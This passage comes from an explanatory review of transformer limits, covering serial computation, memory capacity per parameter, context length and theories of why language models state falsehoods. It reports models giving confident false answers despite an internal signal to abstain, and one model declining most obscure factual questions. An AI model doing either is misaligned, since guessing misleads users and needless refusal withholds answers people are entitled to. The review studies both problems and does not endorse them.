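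The researchers trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications to check whether the models had just seen too few examples. It did well on new problems of the same sizes. But after training on three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems, it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Dziri concluded that the model had not learned the procedure for multiplication.

The TC⁰ bound cannot explain this failure, because integer multiplication is in TC⁰. A more likely cause is that training did not find a general method. Work on addition by Tom Goldstein and colleagues supports this explanation. When they gave a transformer information about each digit's position and trained it on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Without that information, its accuracy was about 3%.

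These 2023 results describe models that predate today's long, trained chains of thought, and a model with a calculator can avoid the multiplication problem entirely. In more recent tests by He and colleagues, erasing the chains of thought of four open models before they answered lowered their scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

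Reasoning does not make the models good at every serial task, however. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the tracking task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Even with its full chain of thought, the model's accuracy was 62% after four rotations, 29% after eight, and never above 7.5% for longer sequences. In theory, a transformer can solve this task at any length by writing one result per rotation, so the failure must lie in what the model learned or how it carried out the steps. Larger models may well do better.

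### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from computational limits in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*. They claim that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that requires more than about N²·d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of each token's vector.

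The argument assumes that the work in one pass does not depend on what the prompt asks, which is true of an ordinary transformer. On a small Llama model, Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. But the vectors in this model have about 3,000 entries, so the formula N²·d gives less than a million. The formula leaves out the multiplications by weight matrices, which account for nearly all the work when a prompt is short.

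They next assume that many everyday tasks need more than N²·d operations. They cite the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time. The theorem proves that problems above the threshold exist, but not that any particular task is one of them. Their example of multiplying two n × n matrices in n³ steps falls below the threshold, because the matrices take at least 2n² tokens to write out, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

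Another example is checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but a standard method called dynamic programming needs only around 400 million operations.

The most serious problem is the paper's assumption that the model does only one pass of computation for the whole answer, when it does one for every token it writes. One of the paper's examples asks for every string of length k that can be made from n tokens. With two symbols and a length of ten, the answer has 1,024 strings, or 10,240 symbols, so the model makes many passes to write it. The paper also says that even counting the strings is impossible, but the count is 2¹⁰.

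Their brief reply about reasoning models, which they call intuitive, is that a single reasoning step may already be too hard and that token budgets are too small. The result that polynomially many tokens reach all of P undermines the first point, because it shows how to break any polynomial-time computation into steps that one pass can do. The second point is sound, and the hierarchy theorem of Le and colleagues supports it. But the limit then depends on how many tokens the model may write, and N²·d is no longer the threshold.

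The argument does not extend to agents that can run code. Such an agent can write a few lines that multiply matrices and have a processor run them. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more, and they list composite systems among the remedies. Some tasks take exponential time by any method, which makes them hard for every computer.

Finally, a model that cannot compute an answer need not hallucinate one, since it can say that it does not know. Sikka and Sikka also count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination, which makes the word "unavoidably" easier to defend but the claim less informative. Their argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a model answering at once, without reasoning or tools, can do only a limited amount of work, which the TC⁰ bound had already established more precisely in 2022.

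### From the theorems to models in use

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. A problem counts as unsolvable in one pass if every shallow circuit gets at least one input wrong at some lengths, even if some circuit is right on nearly all the others. For this reason, He and colleagues ask how accurate a shallow circuit can be on randomly chosen inputs. For the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, a shallow circuit can do essentially no better than guess on long sequences. This result also depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because otherwise a shallow circuit would solve the problem. Nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on mathematics tests and other practical tasks.

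The bounds also apply only when the input is long enough, and they do not specify the length at which a particular model fails. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Multiplying a child's weight by a dose per kilogram takes far fewer consecutive steps than the hundreds that a 24-layer model learned to track.

A transformer may also fail to learn what it can express. Without a chain of thought, He and colleagues' small models reached only 25% accuracy on long sequences from one tracking problem that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. Theorems about expressive power can therefore overstate what trained models do, in addition to understating what transformers can do on short inputs.

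Huang and colleagues narrowed this gap for a simple case. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track five objects by writing out each step. The trained model handled sequences only a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. When they trained it repeatedly on its own solutions, the sequence length it could handle doubled at each stage, up to the maximum their setting allowed.

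## Memory capacity: what the weights store and what the context holds

A transformer can state a fact reliably only if the fact is in its weights or its context. A chain of thought lets the model compute more, but if the year a small museum opened is in neither place, a thousand reasoning tokens will not produce it except by luck. Facts stored in the weights persist across conversations, but a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before it is stored reliably. New text can be used as soon as it is added to the context, but it is lost when the conversation ends.

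### Measuring what the weights store

Ordinary text is a poor test of how much a model has memorized, because the model can often guess what comes next without having stored it. Researchers therefore train models on random data, which can't be guessed from patterns and contains a known number of bits. Picking one of D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits, so a random choice among 1,024 employers carries 10 bits.

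Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person had a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Leaving the name aside, these details carry 47.6 bits. Software turned them into English sentences with varied wording, and the researchers trained models on the sentences from scratch. They then calculated

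$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of the other details. p₁ is the model's loss on a person's name, and p₂ is its loss on the other details, each summed over the relevant tokens. The measure ignores phrases such as "was born on", which contain no knowledge about anyone.

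A model that guesses the details at random has e^p₂ equal to S₀, so the second logarithm is zero. A perfect model has a p₂ of zero and stores all 47.6 bits of detail per person. It still cannot predict whose biography comes next, so its e^p₁ equals N. With 10 million people, that leaves log₂ 16, or 4 bits, for each name, and the whole dataset contains about 516 million bits.

Storage in models with between one million and 500 million parameters peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. About 287 million parameters are therefore enough for the 10 million people. The number and width of the layers had little effect on storage, and models without feed-forward steps stored almost as much. Rounding each trained parameter from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce storage, but rounding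 to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These results required 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, in the same or different words. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Irrelevant text makes rare facts even harder to store. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. Adding a special token before every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. The researchers compare this token to a website's name at the top of a page, which a model can learn to associate with fact-rich text.

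A stored fact may also be hard to use. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that when each biography appears in only one wording, a model can memorise it word for word and still fail almost every question about the person. Varying the wording solved this without using extra capacity.

### Why other measurements give 3.6 and 0.8

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains and the model has memorised the other 10. Adding up the memorised bits over the dataset gives the amount stored.

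The total amount of data a model memorizes rises as the dataset grows and then levels off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Across all the models, the estimated capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional precision was not used to store data.

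*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted this method to much smaller models and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. Each example had four random tokens and a random label, and only the label counted towards storage.

| Study | Data memorised | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 1 million to 500 million | About 2 (1 with 100 exposures) |
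| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | About 100,000 to 20 million | About 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | About 5,500 to 21,000 | 0.785 |

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure from the loss of 16-bit models, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made through quantization, the rounding of parameters to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantization separately. Repetition is a more likely reason for the difference between the two teams' results. Morris's team trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in a dataset of 36,000 appeared about 57,000 times. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in the biography models' training, and those models also had to learn English sentence patterns, which the measure doesn't count.

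The low figure from Song and Ye probably reflects training that discourages memorisation. They used strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables part of the network at each step. Their models were also tiny, and they scored only the label, which leaves out anything the network retains about the four input tokens. They warn that their figure is what the models achieved in these runs, not an upper bound for the architecture. Morris's team likewise calls its figure a lower bound, since training may not find the best weights.

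All neural networks have finite storage, not just transformers. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits in any network, and studies from the 1960s to the 1980s put the capacity of single-layer networks at up to 2 bits per parameter.

A model can keep learning after its storage is full. Morris's team mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold one bit for every 520 tokens, so it cannot memorise its training text and has to find patterns that many passages share. In the team's experiments on real text, predictions for new passages began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. By contrast, when Song and Ye trained small models on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, some learned the general rule straight away, even though they had more than enough capacity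 to memorise the examples.

### Room for fifty billion facts

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stores 2 bits in each and needs 40 bits for a fact. Its weights can then hold

$$\frac{10^{12}\times 2}{40} = 5\times 10^{10}$$

or 50 billion facts. At 0.785 bits per parameter the total would be about 20 billion, and at 3.6 it would be 90 billion. The 40 bits are an assumption, probably a generous one, since all the details of an invented person other than the name took only 47.6. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 1% of this model's 2 trillion. Some of the weights must also store grammar and skills, so the real number of facts would be lower.

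The model would probably run out of training data before it ran out of space. If each mention of a fact takes ten tokens, showing the model 50 billion facts 1,000 times each requires 500 trillion tokens. That is 15 times the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train the larger of its V4 models. With 100 exposures per fact, storage drops to 1 bit per parameter, and 25 billion facts would need 25 trillion tokens. This fits within DeepSeek's total only if the training text consists entirely of facts, each repeated equally often.

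Real text repeats some facts millions of times and others once or twice. A large model is therefore likely to fail to learn many rare facts, even if its weights have room for them.

Larger models can still help with rare facts, because they seem to need fewer repetitions. Song and Ye found that memorising random labels took roughly 12.1 × e^(11.1f) passes over the data, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. That is about 3,100 passes for data that would fill half the capacity and about 37 for data that would fill a tenth, so a model five times larger could learn the same labels in about one-eightieth of the passes. The formula comes from tiny models, so these ratios may not hold for large ones.

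### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

If storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model's knowledge of obscure facts should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of closed models. Its sole author, Bojie Li, is chief scientist at Pine AI and is not the Li of the biography study. He posted the preprint in April 2026 and later revised it.

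The benchmark has 1,400 questions whose answers a model cannot deduce, such as the year a bridge opened. For 345 of them, the model has to give a computer scientist's research field and name a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains questions that all six get wrong.

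Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, and size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² of 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier controlled experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

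Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The "densing law", which holds that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, would predict 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Li found a gain of about two points a month at fixed size. Recent small models reason much better than older ones but do not seem to know many more obscure facts.

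A small gain could still exist even though none was detected. The upper end of the interval is about four points a year, which by the same fit would otherwise require a model 1.8 times larger. The result rules out the rapid progress seen on reasoning tests, but it does not prove that facts are strictly incompressible.

Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined the first version of the preprint. Its scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the preprint's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else.

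Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't trust the lower figure either, and present it as evidence that the estimates depend too much on the scoring. But the finding of no gain over time held in every check they ran, including controls for developer and model family.

In his reply, Li said he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version removes 89 questions and no longer deducts points. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The bounds of the interval generally differ from the estimate by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The interval is less trustworthy above one trillion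 parameters, where Li had very few open models to fit.

A low score can also come from caution. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%. Sonnet 4 may well store the missing facts, but the test treats a refusal as ignorance. (Models that do not refuse often give false answers about rare facts, a problem of veracity.)

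The questions also show how much repetition matters. For prominent places and institutions, models named the right one in 73% of cases but gave the right founding year in only 47%. Li suggests that this is because a famous bridge, for example, appears in thousands of texts, but few of them say when it opened. Thinking can help a model recall a fact already in its weights, but it does not add new facts to them. Turning on thinking mode added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and gave no benefit in the most obscure tier.

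### Advertised and effective context length

A fact missing from the weights can be supplied in the context, but a model may perform poorly long before its advertised window is full. Its effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task to a given standard, so the length varies with the task and the standard. Mohsin and colleagues reported an effective length of 64,000 tokens for a Llama model with a 128,000-token window, but a different test might give a higher or lower figure.

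In the easiest test, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. Suppose a model reading a medical file finds any single entry 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it finds all of ten required entries 82% of the time and all of fifty only 36% of the time. A model's effective context can therefore be shorter for tasks that require many facts than for tasks that require one.

Aggregation is harder because the answer depends on the whole text. To count how often a file mentions a fever, for example, a model must find every mention and add them up. Attention computes a weighted average, which naturally gives a proportion rather than a count. In a file of a million tokens, 500 mentions make up 0.0500% of the text and 501 make up 0.0501%. These proportions differ by one part in 500, which is too small a difference to represent with a single number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit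 format. A model can avoid this problem by spreading the count over several numbers, or by working through the file in parts and writing down a running total.

When a model reasons over a long text, each fact it finds determines what it must look for next. To decide whether a dose is safe, it may have to find a child's kidney result, use it to pick the right row of a table, and then look for the child's weight. Writing down the intermediate results helps, as it did with the question about Chopin's father, but an early mistake misdirects every later search.

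Mohsin and colleagues gave diluted attention as one cause of the decline on long inputs. It is worst when the competing passages resemble the right one. Suppose the file contains 40 recorded weights, and the current one has an attention score 2 higher than each of the other 39. Softmax gives it e² / (e² + 39), or about 16% of the attention among these entries. With only three older weights, it would get 71%. A short file full of near-duplicates can therefore be harder than a long one in which the correct entry stands out.

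A researcher can identify the cause by keeping the relevant passages fixed and adding other text to the input. If unrelated text lowers accuracy, the cause is length itself. If accuracy falls only when the added text resembles the right passage, the model is confusing similar entries. Moving the passage to the beginning, middle or end of the input tests for position effects. Asking the questions without the document shows which ones the model can answer from its weights.

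A longer context window can improve memory, but it also enlarges the key-value cache and increases latency.

### Learning from use

Enlarging a model's context window or network does not make it learn permanently from its users. Suppose a nurse tells the assistant that the hospital has lowered a dose from 15 to 12 milligrams per kilogram. For a child of 20 kilograms, the assistant can then correctly answer 240 milligrams instead of 300, because the new dose is in its context. A new conversation starts with the same weights but without the new dose in context.

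The simplest remedy is for the scaffold to save a note, such as "dose lowered to 12 mg/kg", in a file and put it into the context next time. Notes take effect at once, and people can read and correct them. However, they take up space in the context and preserve only what the model or scaffold selected. They work better for facts such as a changed dose than for skills that take long practice and are hard to put into words.

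Retrieval scales better because the store can be far larger than the context window. But the new guideline is useful only if the search finds it and ranks it above the old one.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, changes the weights. It can improve skills as well as add facts, without taking up space in the context. But one conversation provides only one exposure to a fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach full capacity. A developer would have to rewrite the correction in many forms, or the model might memorise the sentence and still recommend the old dose. New training can also damage older knowledge. Li cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models retained fewer isolated facts after successive stages of fine-tuning.

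Continual-learning methods try to add knowledge without this forgetting. Some mix old training examples with the new ones, which takes extra computation. Others limit how much the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks can change, which leaves less freedom to learn. Still others freeze the original network and train a small set of additional weights. This protects the original network, but the system needs a way to choose between the added sets as they accumulate.

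The lack of lasting learning is therefore a weak example of a structural limit. The attention formula does not require the weights to stay fixed after training. Developers keep them fixed because a stable model is easier to test and cheaper to serve to millions of people, and because updates based on conversations could spread one user's errors or private information to others. Any other network with frozen weights has the same problem. Some designs update a fixed-size memory as they read, but this memory also disappears at the end of a conversation unless the system saves it.

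### One model, two scores

Software that manages the context can make a large difference even when the weights do not change. Suppose a model plays a set of unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules of each one. With a basic scaffold that keeps only the latest moves in the context, it wins 60% of the games. With a scaffold that also saves notes on the rules it has discovered, the same model wins 95%. (The numbers are invented.)

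The 35-point gap cannot come from extra knowledge in the weights. In this case, the lower score understates what the same weights can do in a better system, because part of the apparent limit comes from the software around the model. A fair comparison with another model requires the same scaffold for both.

The two scores would not be enough to tell whether other models would gain as much from the notes. They would also provide little evidence about effective context length, because notes may help by keeping the context short and relevant. They would not be evidence of lasting learning either, because the weights do not change during the games and deleting the notes would erase the gain.

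## Veracity: why models state falsehoods and how this is measured

A model can produce a fluent answer even when the relevant fact is in neither its weights nor its context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. The prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

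### Truth, calibration, faithfulness and honesty

A statement is true if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches a source supplied with the question. The two can conflict when the source is wrong. Suppose the hospital's guideline gives a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram, but the copy in the assistant's context misprints this as 50. If the assistant follows the copy and recommends 1,000 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child, its answer is faithful but dangerously wrong. The correct answer, 300 milligrams, would require it to ignore the copy and so be unfaithful.

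An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct over many answers. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is a weak requirement. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless.

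Honesty means asserting only what one believes. An assistant that learned an outdated drug dose may report it honestly and still be wrong. Researchers have no agreed way to determine what a language model believes, so they rely on substitutes, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer or signals inside the network.

These distinctions affect what theory can prove. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts that a model has to supply from its training. When a model contradicts a document in its context, software could compare the answer with the document and discard the answer. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why such unfaithful statements must occur.

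### Why a calibrated model must err on arbitrary facts

Some facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that comparison. Other facts are arbitrary, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention the lunch, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text.

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a predictable rate, even under ideal conditions. In their setup, the training text consists of documents drawn independently from one source. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every fact is true. The model generates text without a prompt.

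The proof starts with the facts that the training text misses. If we remove one statement from that text, it is new relative to the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

Calibration then constrains the model. If a fifth of what the source produces is missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to devote about a fifth of its own output to statements it has never seen. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that fifth is therefore false. With at least 99% probability,

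$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This version assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

Birthdays are the standard illustration, but this formula gives no useful result for them. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel out almost any share seen once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a version that works for birthdays. It also covers prompts and training text that sometimes answers "I don't know":

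$$\text{share answered falsely} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question is answered exactly once. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training text contains a billion mentions of birthdays, and 200 million of them, or 20%, are the only mention of that person's birthday. Subtracting the next two terms, 0.0055 and 0.0050, shows that a perfectly calibrated model answers at least 18.9% of birthday questions falsely. With only a million mentions and the same 20% share, the lower bound drops to 7.7%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate.

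A simple model comes close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday in the training text. For people whose birthdays are not in the text, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the source and otherwise picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is about 20%.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 200 people appear once each and 100 appear eight times each, two-thirds of the people appear only once, but they account for 200 of the 1,000 mentions. The model's unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. It can be right about people it saw once, and their share of mentions only helps to estimate how often unseen people come up. Real models also make errors about people they saw once, because one exposure is rarely enough to store a fact.

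The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala apply this to invented references. Most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so missing data is an unlikely cause. One alternative explanation is the limited storage in the model's weights.

How far the result applies to deployed models depends on calibration. The first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, because if a model consistently gave its high-probability statements too little probability, scaling those probabilities up would lower the loss. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. The bound therefore describes a model at the end of its first training stage, and a finished product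 can do better than the bound.

### From writing valid text to recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived their birthday result from a more general one, which connects generating text to a familiar problem in machine learning, sorting items into two classes. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training source, and half are drawn at random from the set ℰ of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|ℰ|, and as rejected otherwise. The theorem, in its version without prompts, is

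$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of test items the model sorts wrongly, and |𝒱| is the number of valid statements.

The proof considers the two possible sorting mistakes separately. A falsehood that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|ℰ|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|ℰ|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate.

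If the model rejects true statements, the argument relies on calibration, which requires the model to generate statements with probabilities at or below the threshold about as often as the source does. Each true statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|ℰ|, so together the true ones account for at most |𝒱|/|ℰ| of the model's output. The rest of this low-probability output must be false.

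The bound can be very tight, as with the birthday of someone the model has never encountered. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

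The theorem implies that the known causes of sorting errors also cause false statements. One cause is the lack of a pattern to learn. A good model learns to recognise misspellings and rarely produces them because spelling follows patterns, but it is more likely to get birthdays wrong because they follow none. Other causes include problems that are too hard to compute, questions unlike those in training, and errors in the training text, which the model may repeat.

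### Proofs that every model errs somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more sweeping conclusion without using probability. Like the theorem by Mohsin and colleagues, it uses diagonalization. The proof takes a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, and defines the right answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. The list of models can include every computable model, because each is a program and programs are finite strings of symbols.

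The proof does not establish a useful error rate. One can make every model fail infinitely often by matching questions with models in blocks, first model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Model 1 is then guaranteed one error per block, which gives 100 errors in 5,050 questions (about 2%) after 100 blocks and 1,000 errors in 500,500 questions (about 0.2%) after 1,000 blocks. As the blocks continue, the number of guaranteed errors grows without limit, but their share of all questions approaches zero.

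In the proof, "I don't know" also counts as an error. If model 5 outputs those words, the right answer to question 5 is by definition something else, but the model has asserted nothing false. Kalai and colleagues respond similarly to claims that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless for conversation. They also cite theoretical work in which any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

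Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, refined this trade-off within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements in this framework are true. They proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates. If the world contains at most *K* facts and all |*U*| unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the chance that any given unseen statement the model might generate is true is at most *K*/|*U*|, which is tiny. Giving up calibration therefore does not prevent hallucination unless the model also stops generating new statements.

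They also bounded the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ (δ here is a chosen risk of failure and has nothing to do with miscalibration),

$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

where *g*(*U*) is the share of the model's output that is new and *g*(*H*) is the share that is false. If there is one fact for every million unseen statements and δ is 1%, the bracket equals 0.9999. A model whose output is 5% new then makes false statements at least 4.9995% of the time.

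This answers a question that Kalai and Vempala had left partly open, whether enough training data could eliminate hallucination. Without the assumption about equal expected frequencies, their bound weakened as the data grew and eventually ruled nothing out. The new bound does not depend on the amount of data, but it shrinks by a factor of *K* + 1 when expressed in terms of missing facts. With a million facts, 20% of them missing by frequency, it guarantees only about one false statement in five million.

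The result also relies on an odd definition of truth. A statement counts as a fact only if the source could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that is not in Wikipedia. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out learning from patterns. Under this assumption, a correct sum missing from the training text is no more likely to be true than an invented birthday.

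Das and Srivastava trained very simple models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of the models' text that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

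### Where the transformer comes in

None of these theorems depends on the transformer architecture. Kalai and Vempala say so in their abstract, and the sorting theorem applies to any way of fitting a probability distribution to text. A different network that fits the same data equally well faces the same bounds, so the theorems don't support the premise that models state falsehoods because of their architecture.

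Architecture can also cause errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model can use only "out of" to predict the next word. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Attention removes this limit because it lets a model use the whole sentence.

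A transformer can miscount letters because of how it represents text and because it answers without first writing out its reasoning. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts correctly by spelling out the word first.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside transformers for what determines whether they answer or refuse. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer or for which the necessary document was missing. Before the model generated its first token, they took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal. A positive difference means the model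 is more likely to answer than refuse. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The difference helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On average, it was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive difference. This share ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

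Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and feed-forward steps that influenced whether a model answered or refused, which made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components. Components in earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers favoured refusal, but too weakly to offset this. Even amplifying the components that favour refusal by a factor of 1,000 barely reduced the number of wrong answers.

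These models therefore carried a usable warning signal that their output often did not reflect. If such a signal counts as a belief, this is a failure of honesty more than of knowledge. The study tested only transformers and did not vary their original training, so it cannot show whether the transformer design causes the weakness. The researchers note that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing.

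### How grading rewards a guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that falsehoods persist because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday.

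Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for software and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and admitting ignorance may still score lower than giving a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

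This argument is about incentives and does not measure how much grading contributes to the problem. OpenAI's 2025 post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

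$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

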